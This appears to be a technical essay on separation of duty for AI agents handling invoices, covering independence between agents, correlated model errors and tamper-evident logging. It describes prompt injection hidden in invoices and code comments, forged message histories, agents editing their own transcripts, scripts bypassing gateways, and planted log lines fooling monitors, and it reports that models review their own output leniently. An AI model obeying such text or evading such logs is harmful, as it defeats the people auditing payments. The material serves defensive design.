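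Auditors can search the records afterward for people who took conflicting steps. *Process mining* reconstructs the path of every case from the recorded events, so auditors can check them all. In Fluxicon's *The Benefits of Process Mining in Auditing*, Erik Davelaar, an auditor at KPMG, contrasts this with the usual sample of 25 cases. In one of his projects, the client's system did not enforce the access rules at all, but the auditors could still find violations of separation of duty in the log.

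The best count comes from Jans and colleagues' study of SAP data covering 10,000 order lines. They found no case of the same person both signing and releasing an order. But in 21 cases, the person who released the order also recorded the arrival of the goods, which the company had not configured the system to prevent. The researchers do not report that any of the 21 cases was fraud.

Those 21 lines are 0.21% of the total, but at least 3,066 lines could not have broken the rule because they went from release to invoice and payment with no record of a delivery. Leaving those out raises the rate to about 0.3%. A release covers a whole order, though, so several of the 21 lines may come from one person's actions on a single order.

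If auditors had picked 25 of the 10,000 lines at random, they would have had only about a 5% chance of including any of the 21.

The missing deliveries also show how a search for conflicts can fail. At this company, an employee could choose whether an order line needed a delivery record before payment. Someone who wanted to pay for goods that never came could turn that requirement off, and a search for people who had both released an order and recorded its delivery would find nothing. A rule that payment must follow a delivery record would catch this.

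In *Case Study*, Handler and Preslmayr (2023) report that city auditors in Vienna also checked every case, examining order and invoice releases for all 2,550 purchases from 2019. But the auditors could not fully answer two of their questions, partly because some steps had left no data.

Searching the records for violations afterwards suits an office that needs exceptions, because work can continue and an auditor can later ask why Ana recorded a delivery for an order she released. Knowing that someone may look can also deter fraud. But by the time an auditor finds a false invoice, the money is usually gone. Deterrence also works only on those with something to lose, so with AI agents it has to work on the people or companies responsible for them.

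### Which obstacles a common log of tool calls would remove

If all of a company's agents make their calls through one gateway, the gateway can check the rules before a tool runs, much as the workflow engine queried the monitor in Burri and colleagues' prototype. Programmers then don't have to build a separate check into every application. The gateway also collects events from the purchasing, warehouse and payment systems in one place, so nobody has to reconstruct them from database tables. But the history is still scattered if employees also work directly in those systems.

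A shared log does not by itself link the records that belong to the same purchase. Suppose Ana calls `release_order` with `order_id` set to 4500, and later calls `receive_goods` with `delivery_id` set to 88. Neither logged event shows that delivery 88 belongs to order 4500. The company can solve this by making the order number and line required arguments of `receive_goods`, and having the tool reject a delivery that doesn't match. Without such a link, the monitor has the same difficulty matching records as Jans and colleagues, but must resolve it before answering the request.

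The company will still need exceptions and has to decide who may grant them. The monitor should refuse an exception from anyone who has already acted on the invoice. A log makes exceptions easier to control, because each can be recorded as an event with a name and a reason. This is safer than switching a control off for everyone and relying on someone to switch it back on.

Using agents only partly solves the problem of identifying who is acting. An agent can present its credential with every call, so nobody can take over a session by sitting down at an unattended keyboard, but anyone who copies the credential can still act as Ana. A credential also cannot show whether Ben's agent is independent of Ana's.

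## When two agents count as two different parties

All the rules so far compare identities. A recent example is *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents AI agents may rely on. In its governed mode, the principal who publishes a version of a document must not be the one who wrote it. The check runs behind the API, so nobody can avoid it by tampering with the user interface. But it establishes only that two identifiers differ, so someone with two accounts could write a document with one and publish it with the other.

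Simon and Zurko tried to deal with this in Adage by letting administrators group a user's principals under one *actor* and write rules about actors. They admitted that the system cannot verify that the group is complete. Administrators have to check that another way, such as by comparing the accounts with the payroll.

A monitor for agents can use the same idea. Let party(p) be the accountable party behind principal p, and let

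DoneByParty(p, o) = {a : (q, a, o) ∈ H for some q with party(q) = party(p)}

The object-based rule then allows p to perform a on o exactly when DoneByParty(p, o) ⊆ {a}. This takes almost no extra computation, but party(p) comes from outside the history, and a wrong value defeats the rule as completely as a missing event does.

It also isn't obvious whom to name as the party behind an agent. If a company counts as the party behind all fifty of its agents, then once one agent has handled a step of invoice 17, the other forty-nine can't perform any of the invoice's other steps. It is more useful to name the employee or team that can change the agent's instructions. An administrator who can change every agent's instructions is still a single party behind all of them.

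Different parties protect against fraud, but separation of duty should also catch honest errors. With agents there is a further danger, *manipulated input*, which is text in a document or message that makes an agent do what an outsider wants. Suppose Ana has entered invoice 17 and Ben now asks to verify it. The protection depends on what Ana and Ben are:

| Ana and Ben | Names in a basic log | Monitor's answer | Fraud by whoever controls an agent | Error | Manipulated input |
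|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents sharing a service account | One | Refuse | Ben can't complete it | Ben can't complete it | Ben can't complete it |
| One agent with two credentials | Two | Allow | No protection | Weakened check | Very little protection |
| Two agents with the same model and instructions | Two | Allow | None if one person controls both | Some protection | Little protection |
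| Two agents with different models and owners | Two | Allow | Protection unless the owners collude | Better, but errors overlap | Probably better |

The last three rows look the same in a log that records only the principal.

### Two agents sharing a service account

Suppose Ana and Ben both log in as `invoice-agent`. If Ana enters invoice 17 and Ben tries to verify it, the monitor refuses because the log lists `invoice-agent` as the account that entered it. This happens even if Ana and Ben run different models for different teams. The control still works, because someone with another account has to verify the invoice, but the company gains nothing from having two agents.

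If agents share an account, the log can't show which of them made a false entry. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* lists sharing an account among the practices to avoid, because it makes actions hard to trace to individual agents. The same problem arises if a gateway logs in to the accounts system under its own name and doesn't pass on the caller's name.

The monitor can rely on the names that agents put in a call's arguments only if the login system verifies them. Otherwise, one agent could write "Ana" on Monday and "Ben" on Tuesday.

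### Two credentials for one agent

Suppose a single agent enters the invoice with Ana's credential and verifies it with Ben's, all in one conversation. The log lists two principals, so the monitor allows both steps, and whoever controls the agent can complete the task alone.

The second step is also a poor check on errors. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as code patches for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the model received a patch to examine in a fresh conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated the patch in the same turn it wrote the patch, or in a later turn of the same conversation.

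The models tended to be more lenient about their own earlier turns. In one test, ratings made in a fresh context ranked a working patch above a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model had written the patch in the previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The ratings rose most for wrong patches, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch. Letting the models reason more did not reliably help.

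Khullar and colleagues also planted code comments that told the models to do something insecure, and kept the patches in which the models obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was already in the conversation as the model's own output. If a supplier hides an instruction in invoice 17, an agent that follows it may therefore also approve the result.

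Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on the bias. The conversation had a larger effect than the label, so a second credential does not reduce the bias. Running the verification in a new conversation should reduce it, although the same person still controls both steps.

An agent can also start a child agent that has its own credential. *AuthorityLens* (2026) scores how much each principal in a system can bring about, and splits the credit when two principals must act together. With OpenAI's Codex, the main assistant's score stayed the same however many children it started, because the children only added more ways to act. With Gemini, adding a model that had to review actions cut the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468. The score depends on who has to act, so a reviewer that approved everything would get the same share as a careful one.

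### Two agents with the same model and instructions

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben are separate agents with their own conversations but the same model and instructions. The log again shows two principals. If one employee maintains the instructions, that employee could change both agents at once by adding "treat deliveries from Acme as confirmed". If a different employee controls each agent's copy of the instructions, the separation again protects against fraud, but the agents are still likely to make the same mistakes.

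Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how independently LLM-written programs fail. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 problems in five languages, then combined the solutions by majority vote. For each group of programs, they compared how much voting improved reliability with how much it would have if the programs had failed independently.

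| Three programs from | Share of the ideal improvement |
|---|---|
| The same model | 27% |
| At least two models | 44% |
| The same style of prompt | 41% |
| At least two styles of prompt | 44% |

Changing the model therefore helped much more than changing the prompt. The prompts differed only in style, with one asking for step-by-step reasoning and another for an unconventional solution. Rewording Ben's instructions probably won't make him much more independent of Ana, but telling him to check different records might.

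Verification is closer to reviewing an answer than to writing a second one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as reviewers on nine sets of problems. Their measure was

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

For example, if 60% of a model's answers are right and 75% of the answers the reviewer accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models reviewed their own answers, larger when they reviewed a related model's, and largest when they reviewed an unrelated model's. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled the ones it was reviewing, the more wrong answers it accepted.

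#### Whether models favour their own work

Many earlier studies found that models prefer their own answers to those of other models. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of this apparent preference came from difficulty judging the answers. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it may pick any wrong answer, including its own.

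Researchers repeated four earlier experiments that measured how strongly a model favoured its own wrong answer over a better one, then replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. One small Qwen model gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of being better. Subtracting the figure for other models' inferior answers left only 4.9 points of real self-preference. Across the experiments, uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the apparent bias, and roughly half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

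*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that removed writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored the models' choices without knowing which model had made them. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

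This is reassuring about favouritism, but a copy may still be a poor reviewer. If Ben accepts Ana's mistake because the same invoice confused him, the company loses as much money as if he had favoured her.

A reviewer can also be too generous without being confused. In a business test by Anthropic, a shop agent called Claudius needed a second agent, Seymour, acting as chief executive, to approve its financial decisions. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But Seymour's approvals were a weak check on individual requests. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and tripled the number of refunds.

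#### One text that misleads both

Two copies of a model are likely to react similarly to a hidden instruction. Ana can also pass the instruction on, for example by copying it into a notes field that Ben reads. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents are especially likely to act on unauthorised requests, because models tend to trust the output they receive and developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind a prompt.

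Simon and Zurko described an older version of this danger, in which a malicious program running on an authorising officer's computer could submit both of the authorisations a payment needed. They suggested that the officer confirm each use of the role through a channel the program couldn't imitate. For agents, the equivalent is to have a person confirm large payments on a screen neither agent can control.

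### Two agents with different models and owners

Suppose an agent called Ana runs on one company's model and belongs to the purchasing team, while an agent called Ben runs on another company's model and belongs to the warehouse team. If neither team can change the other's agent, a deliberate fraud needs someone from each team, which is the protection separation of duty was meant to give. The basic log still shows only the agents' names, not their models or teams.

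For honest errors, different models are better than copies but much less independent than the names suggest. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict:

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
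|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from Writer agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A log could therefore list two different models as reviewers even though they are nearly interchangeable in that role.

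These shared errors also affect reviews. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate less accurate models, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that judges give higher scores to models that behave like them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

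It is less clear whether better models will help. Kim and colleagues found more overlap in the errors of accurate models, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways when writing code. Nogueira and colleagues tested mostly small or older models, so their percentages may not hold for the best agents of late 2026. But models still shared errors in a more recent study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

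People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. On that evidence, a company that replaced two employees with agents from two different AI developers would lose much of the independence between the two parties.

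#### How much a dependent reviewer is worth

In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. A second model can still help in separation of duty, which works by veto instead of majority vote. Ben's refusal alone stops the payment and brings in someone else, so he doesn't have to outvote Ana or find the right answer himself.

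Suppose Ana makes errors in 200 of 10,000 invoices. If Ben misses 10% of them, 20 get through. If he shares so many of her blind spots that he misses half, 100 get through. That is still half as many as without him, but he is much less useful than his overall accuracy suggests. To estimate how many he will miss, the company should test him on mistakes Ana has made, because a test on random errors would make him look better than he is.

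In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers independently wrote versions of the same missile-defence program. In the repeat, coding agents from five toolmakers produced 48 working versions, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake, computing the wrong circle around three points. Combining three versions by majority vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

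Different models may also react differently to manipulated input, but an attacker can write text aimed at both. Giving Ben different evidence is a stronger defence. If he checks invoice 17 against the warehouse's delivery record and never reads the supplier's document, text hidden in the invoice can't reach him unless Ana or another system copies it across. This also prevents errors in the invoice from misleading him.

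### Separating the people who write the steps

If programs make the decisions, it may make more sense to separate the people behind them. Sandhu considered this in 1990 with the example of a cheque voucher, where the approval program might decide whether to pay, for instance by checking that the supplier had delivered the goods. Sandhu argued that the company should keep preparing, approving and issuing as three separate programs, and apply separation of duty to the people who write, maintain and install them, so that no single programmer can modify all three.

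Sandhu was answering a view in Weber's 1988 textbook *EDP Auditing* that dividing an automated process into three steps brings no benefit. On that view, one program can do everything as long as its programmer isn't the person who uses it in production.

Weber's approach has an advantage for simple checks. A program that compares an invoice with an order and a delivery record gives the same answer no matter how many accounts run it. Splitting it into three adds calls and log entries without adding judgement. One small program is also easier to test than three that have to work together.

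Its weakness is that a programmer can profit without running the program. The programmer could add a hidden exception for a friend's company, and an innocent clerk would then run the program on the friend's invoices as usual. Under Sandhu's approach, the exception would have to get past a step written by someone else.

Read literally, though, Sandhu's condition has the same gap as the history-based rule. It stops one programmer from modifying all three steps but not two of them. If each set A₁, A₂ and A₃ contains the people who can change one step, the literal condition is

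A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃ = ∅

A programmer who controls both approving and issuing could still let a friend's false invoice through, even if the person who wrote the preparation step did nothing wrong. It is safer to require that no two of the sets share a member.

With AI agents, the people who "write the steps" are those who set the instructions, choose the model and tools, and decide when to install an update. A company can assign different people to do this for Ana and for Ben. But if both agents use the same model, the same people trained it, and an update may change both agents on the same day. Using two models, or at least installing updates for Ana and Ben at different times, reduces this shared dependence.

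Different authors can also make the same mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers at two universities worked without communicating, yet their programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. Sandhu's approach therefore protects better against fraud than against error.

Weber's condition is harder to meet with an agent than with an ordinary program, because an ordinary program treats the words on an invoice as data, while an agent may follow them as instructions. By hiding a command in an invoice, a supplier can partly program the agent that decides whether to pay it. Keeping the official programmer away from production doesn't prevent this, so a single agent that reads invoices shouldn't perform every step of processing them. A company could let the agent enter the invoice and use an ordinary program, written by someone else, for the final match.

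### Identity fields in the log

Both approaches need more information than the name on the credential. The table lists the fields that each event should contain or link to, and how a monitor or auditor can use them.

| Field | If different people must write each step | If one agent may do every step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, with the conversation or run | Detect one agent acting under two credentials | Identify which agent did the work |
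| Model version | Detect steps that depend on the same model | Confirm that the company tested the version that ran |
| Instructions and tools, by version | Find who wrote, changed and installed each step | Find the people who must not use the agent in production |
| Owner | Check that different parties control the steps | Establish who answers for the agent |
| Person represented | Detect one employee directing several steps | Check that this person did not write or change the agent |

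The agent and the person it acts for need separate fields. Suppose an employee called Maria asks one agent, Ana, to enter invoice 17 and then another, Ben, to verify it. The agents may have different models and owners, but Maria has directed both steps. AWS describes a login token that names the agent in a field called `sub` and the user in one called `onBehalfOf`. A monitor that received both names could apply the rule to Maria as well as to the agents.

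When an agent acts on its own initiative, the second field is blank, so the monitor should use the agent's owner instead. It should not treat two blanks as two different people. If one agent starts another, the log should also name the parent. AWS recommends including the parent's identifier in the session name when a parent agent takes on a child's role directly.

The log can store a fingerprint computed from the text of the instructions. Editing even one word changes the fingerprint. The fingerprint alone doesn't identify people, so it must link to a record of who wrote, approved and installed that version. The log should keep these values as they were when the agent acted. If Ben used the same model as Ana on Monday and switched to a different one on Tuesday, looking up Ben's model on Wednesday would make Monday's check appear more independent than it was.

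Some of these fields are only as reliable as the party that supplies them. A credential can prove that a call came from Ben's account, but not which model produced it. If the company hosts Ben, its own systems can record the model and instructions. If a supplier or contractor hosts Ben, the log contains only that firm's statement of them, and the company may need a contract or an audit to support it.

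The monitor should read these fields, but the reviewing agent usually doesn't need to. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed models the same choices labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". The first label raised average scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale compared with the second, regardless of who had made the choice. Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship had little effect on judgements of code and risk, so the bias may be smaller when there are facts to check. Even so, Ben can verify a delivery without knowing who entered the invoice, so leaving the name out has no drawback.

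## Complete and tamper-evident logs of tool calls

Names and model versions are no help if Ana's entry of invoice 17 never reached the log. A history can also contain an action that never happened, or someone can alter it later. A log can be free of one of these faults and still have the others, so they need separate names:

- A log is *complete* for a rule if it contains every action the rule depends on, whatever route the action took.
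- It is *true* if each action happened as the record describes.
- It is *tamper-evident* if a reader can detect later changes and deletions.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar measures for agent logs. Coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity score is the share of required fields preserved for each action. The paper also grades protection against tampering from 0 (none) to 3 (signed entries that an outsider can check). None of these measures tests whether a field is true. A signed entry recording that Ben verified invoice 17 would score well on all three even if he never verified it.

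### How one missing event changes the answer

Suppose Ana enters invoice 17 by a route that bypasses the log, and then she and Cho both ask to authorise it. If the rule forbids people from authorising invoices they have entered, the monitor finds no entry by Ana and lets her authorise it. If the rule requires that someone else has entered the invoice, the monitor finds no entry at all and refuses Cho, who is entitled to authorise it.

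A false event does the reverse. Suppose Ana's entry is in the log, but so is an entry by Ben that never happened:

| Fault in the log | "The requester never entered it" | "Someone else has entered it" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's entry is missing | Wrongly allows Ana | Wrongly refuses Cho |
| Ben's entry is false | Wrongly refuses Ben | Wrongly allows Ana |

This holds for any rule of these two kinds, because adding an event to the log can only make "has done" true and "never did" false. If an event is missing, a "never did" check can pass when it should fail. A false event can cause the same error in a "someone else has done" check.

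A rule that uses both conditions is safer. If Ana's entry is missing and nobody else has entered the invoice, the monitor refuses everyone, and someone will investigate. But Ana can still pay if Ben enters the invoice again through the gateway.

The accounts system could close most of this gap by numbering every change to an invoice, so that Ana's unlogged entry is change 1 and Ben's is change 2. A monitor that has change 2 but not change 1 can detect that its history is incomplete and refuse. If the latest change is missing, the monitor's numbers are still consecutive, so it must also check the current number in the accounts system before it decides.

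A missing field is easier to handle than a missing event. Nian and colleagues prove that if every relevant record lacks a field the rule needs, nobody can decide from the log whether anyone broke the rule, but the monitor can detect the empty field and refuse. Their coverage measures, however, don't distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each step, but leave the problem open.

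### Where to record a tool call

The agent's own *message history* is the most convenient record but the weakest evidence. It is the list of messages, tool calls and results that the software sends to the model at each step. *Trusted Message History*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit Strands Agents, warns that an agent treats this history as trusted input. If an application loads the history from a source it doesn't control, whoever wrote it can include the result of a call that never ran. For example, the history might show that invoice 17 was successfully verified, even though the accounts system never received the call.

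In the toolkit's Python version, a forged history can even cause an action, because if the last message contains a tool call, the agent runs that tool immediately without calling the model. Strands Agents advises developers to load only history that their own application produced, or that it keeps in storage nothing else can write to. This protects the agent from outsiders, but it doesn't protect the company from whoever controls the application, who may be the person under suspicion where separation of duty is concerned.

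Storing the history on disk doesn't help if the agent can change the file. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line coding agents and found that each writes its transcript to files that its own tools can modify. None of them checks the transcript's integrity when it resumes a session. The paper calls for an append-only log of every tool call, kept outside the agent.

The next candidate is the *agent framework*, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe a tool that patches the client libraries of 14 frameworks so that each call goes to a checking service before it runs. They state that the tool doesn't cover calls made outside the patched client. An agent that can run shell commands could write a script that contacts the accounts system directly, and the framework would record only that the agent ran a script.

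A gateway doesn't depend on each agent's framework. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* notes that its gateway works with CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. A gateway can record refused calls as well as successful ones, but not what happens inside a tool. If `enter_invoice` also matches the invoice to a delivery and marks it as verified, the gateway can record only one call, although the accounts system has completed two steps.

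An operating system can record the programs, files and network connections used on a machine, including those used by a script that bypasses the gateway. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends such tracing for detecting bypass attempts, but warns that the recorded events are not automatically linked to the agent's actions. To link them, the agent software has to pass an identifier into each tool's process and logs. Even then, a record of an encrypted connection to the accounts system at 10:02 doesn't include the invoice number.

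The accounts system can record the actions on invoice 17 most completely, because it also handles the work of human officers and older software, such as a program that imports suppliers' bills every night.

| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Message history | Calls and results sent to one model | Other agents, people and older software; forged messages look normal |
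| Agent framework | Calls through the framework | Calls from scripts and other programs; people and older software |
| Gateway | Calls from every connected agent, including refused ones | Direct access to tools; people and older software |
| Operating system | Programs, files and connections on one machine | Usually the invoice and the step; work on other machines |
| Accounts system | Changes through the application by agents, people and older software | Direct edits to its database; calls the gateway refused; steps in other systems |

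A company that can keep only one log for the invoice rule should therefore keep it in the accounts system, provided the gateway passes on each agent's name. Two logs are better, because each can reveal gaps in the other. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents that do more than their task requires, used two recording channels and compared the files before and after each run, because an action the observer misses is also missing from the verdict.

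The same comparison works for invoices. Each night, the company could check every change in the accounts system against the calls at the gateway. Changes under a human officer's name need no matching call. If a change under Ana's credential has no matching call, then her agent, or someone with her credential, reached the system without going through the gateway.

### Gaps in the records of real agents

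Most public records of agents' actions come from benchmarks, and they would contain too little detail for separation of duty. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checks recorded runs from three benchmarks against rules in metric first-order temporal logic. AgentDojo tests whether text planted in an agent's data can hijack it, STAC contains chains of harmless-looking tool calls that together cause harm, and R-Judge is a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

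| Field | AgentDojo (6,899 runs) | STAC (483) | R-Judge (571) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Identifier of the object | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Real timestamp | None | None | None |

One group of rules required an approval before any risky action, such as a payment or deletion. The AgentDojo runs contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action. Any rule that requires someone else to have acted first will do the same when the history contains no such action. These rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks by GPT-4o agents, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

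Better logging alone wouldn't have fixed AgentDojo, because its user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues then searched 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose agents must ask before changing anything. In 52.5% of them, the user gave permission before the change. None of the benchmark's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a log of tool calls would omit these approvals. For the monitor to count Ben's approval of an invoice, he needs to call `verify_invoice` under his own credential rather than type "yes, go ahead" into a chat.

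Benchmarks are designed to measure attacks or task success, and a company's production logs may be more detailed. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a similar gap in a wider set of agent records, which mainly help developers to debug. A tool history may show a message that an agent sent but omit the request that authorised the recipient or the policy that allowed the message. Protection against tampering is even rarer, and Nian and colleagues found it in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

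In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) planted faults in 120 agent runs and left another 120 clean. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7% of the faults, while their fuller records exposed 98.3%, and neither raised a false alarm. The low score is less of a problem for separation of duty than it seems, because many of the faults occurred inside the agent's software, for example when a summary of a long conversation dropped one of the user's instructions. The invoice rule depends instead on who called which tool on which invoice, which a good tool-call log contains. The fuller records also had an advantage, because the researchers designed them around the same kinds of failure that they planted.

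#### False entries from planted text

Kekatos and colleagues also tested how easily an outsider could plant a false history. One of their rules flags a bank transfer unless the payee already appears as a sender or recipient in the account's data. The researchers took 403 runs that this rule had flagged and added one line to each, naming the attacker's account in the format of a genuine entry. The rule then accepted the payee in 94% of them. A similar rule about email recipients failed in 99% of 203 runs.

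The remedy was to accept a payee only if it came from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. A planted line is not the result of any lookup, so it no longer had any effect. The stricter rule caught as many attacks as before, but it would still fail if the attacker controlled the lookup tool.

For invoice 17, the monitor should count Ben's verification only if it handled both his call and the accounts system's reply. A document or message that mentions a verification should never count as one. The record then establishes only that Ben's agent made the call and the accounts system accepted it, not that the goods arrived.

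### Hash chains

Someone may alter a complete and accurate log later. Suppose Ana has entered invoice 17, Ben has verified it, and an administrator who is friends with Ana changes the name on the first event to Cho. The log no longer shows that Ana entered the invoice, so she can now authorise the payment. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable.

It relies on a hash function H, which computes a short fingerprint from data of any length. The common function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. Let e₁, e₂, … be the events and ‖ mean "joined to". The log starts from a fixed value h₀ and stores with each event

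hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Each fingerprint therefore depends on the current event and, through the previous fingerprint, on every event before it:

1. Ana enters invoice 17, and the log stores h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁).
2. Ben verifies it, and the log stores h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂).
3. The administrator replaces "Ana" with "Cho" in e₁. Anyone who recalculates H(h₀ ‖ e₁) now gets a value different from the stored h₁.
4. The administrator replaces h₁ with the new value. Now h₂ no longer matches.
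5. The administrator replaces h₂ as well, and the whole chain is consistent again.

The last step succeeds unless someone has a copy of the original h₂ in a place the administrator can't change. Anyone with that 32-byte copy can detect a change to any earlier event. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, also numbers its log entries so that a check can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one. It lets operators fetch the latest hash and store it elsewhere, because otherwise a privileged user could rewrite the entire table undetected.

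A hash chain alone does not reveal a change to the final event in a log, because no later event contains that event's hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited or deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone revealed the change at nine of the ten positions and missed only the one at the final event.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) presents a method for protecting log entries written before an attacker captures the logging machine. The attacker cannot read those entries, or change or destroy them without detection. One way to protect old entries from forgery is to seal each with a secret key, replace the key with its own hash, and erase the old key. The captured machine then contains only the current key, and the attacker cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier ones.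 A separate trusted machine keeps the first key and can recalculate the rest to check the seals.

No such method protects entries written after an attacker captures the logging machine, because the attacker then has everything the machine uses to write a genuine entry. If Ana's friend takes over the machine on Monday night, Monday's entries are still protected, but the friend could fabricate Tuesday's.

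Chains are also slow for an outsider to check. To prove that Ana's entry belongs to a chain of a million events, the log must supply a 32-byte hash for every later event. For an entry in the middle, this means 500,000 hashes, or 16 megabytes.

### Merkle trees with signed roots

A *Merkle tree* needs far less. It combines the hashes in pairs instead of in a line. With four events:

1. The log hashes each event separately, giving a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃) and d = H(e₄).
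2. It hashes neighbouring pairs, giving ab = H(a ‖ b) and cd = H(c ‖ d).
3. It hashes those two results into the *root*, H(ab ‖ cd).
4. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of events and the time.

The root depends on every event, so changing any of them changes it. (Real logs also mark event hashes and pair hashes differently, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.)

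Suppose an auditor has the signed root and wants proof that e₃ is in the log. The operator supplies e₃ and two hashes, d and ab. The auditor calculates c from e₃, then cd from c and d, then the root from ab and cd. If the result matches the signed root, the auditor knows that e₃ is in the log without needing the other events.

The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, or log₂ n hashes (rounded up) for a log of n events, so doubling the log adds one hash. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million events needs about 20 hashes. These take 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and the proof also includes the event, its position and the signed root.

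A *consistency proof* shows that a log has changed only by having new events added at the end. Suppose the auditor kept the root of the first four events, and the log now has eight. The new root should be the hash of two values joined together, the old root and a hash that covers events five to eight. The operator supplies that second value, and the auditor checks the calculation. If someone has since altered e₁, the operator can't supply a value that passes the check. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

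#### Measured performance and Certificate Transparency

Crosby and Wallach designed a tree of this kind for an untrusted logger (*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, 2009). Auditors challenge the logger to prove that particular events are still present and that the current log agrees with earlier versions. The prototype handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits per second. At that rate, the 30,000 events from a day of 10,000 invoices would take about 17 seconds. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such a tree for agents' actions on a personal computer, cites Crosby and Wallach's result that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 kilobytes. In a hash chain of that length, a proof for an event in the middle would need 1.28 gigabytes of hashes alone.

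The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a 2013 standard for public logs of website certificates. A certificate links a website's name to its encryption key. If an authority issues one for a bank's website to a criminal, the bank can find it in the logs and have the authority revoke it. The logs stop anyone from using a false certificate in secret for long, but they don't prevent authorities from issuing one. *Right to History* says the logs protect billions of certificates.

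The system also gives websites a strong reason to keep the logs complete. Major browsers reject a public certificate unless it comes with evidence that a log has received it, so an unlogged certificate is almost useless. A company could treat payments the same way. The accounts system would refuse `authorise_payment` unless the request came with proofs that the log records the right people entering and verifying the invoice. If an agent skipped the log, its invoice would not be paid.

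This works for steps that a payment requires, but not for steps that would disqualify the requester, because Ana has no reason to submit proof that she entered invoice 17. To cover those steps, the accounts system must refuse to *enter* an invoice until the log has accepted the event.

### What the proofs leave open

None of these structures can reveal an event that nobody submitted. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. They suggest that running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it has loaded would help, because an outsider could then check that nobody had disabled the recording. This would not reveal a call that bypassed the gateway. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents, states that an auditor can verify the completeness of its log without trusting the operator, but this can be true only of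 the decisions that entered its chain.

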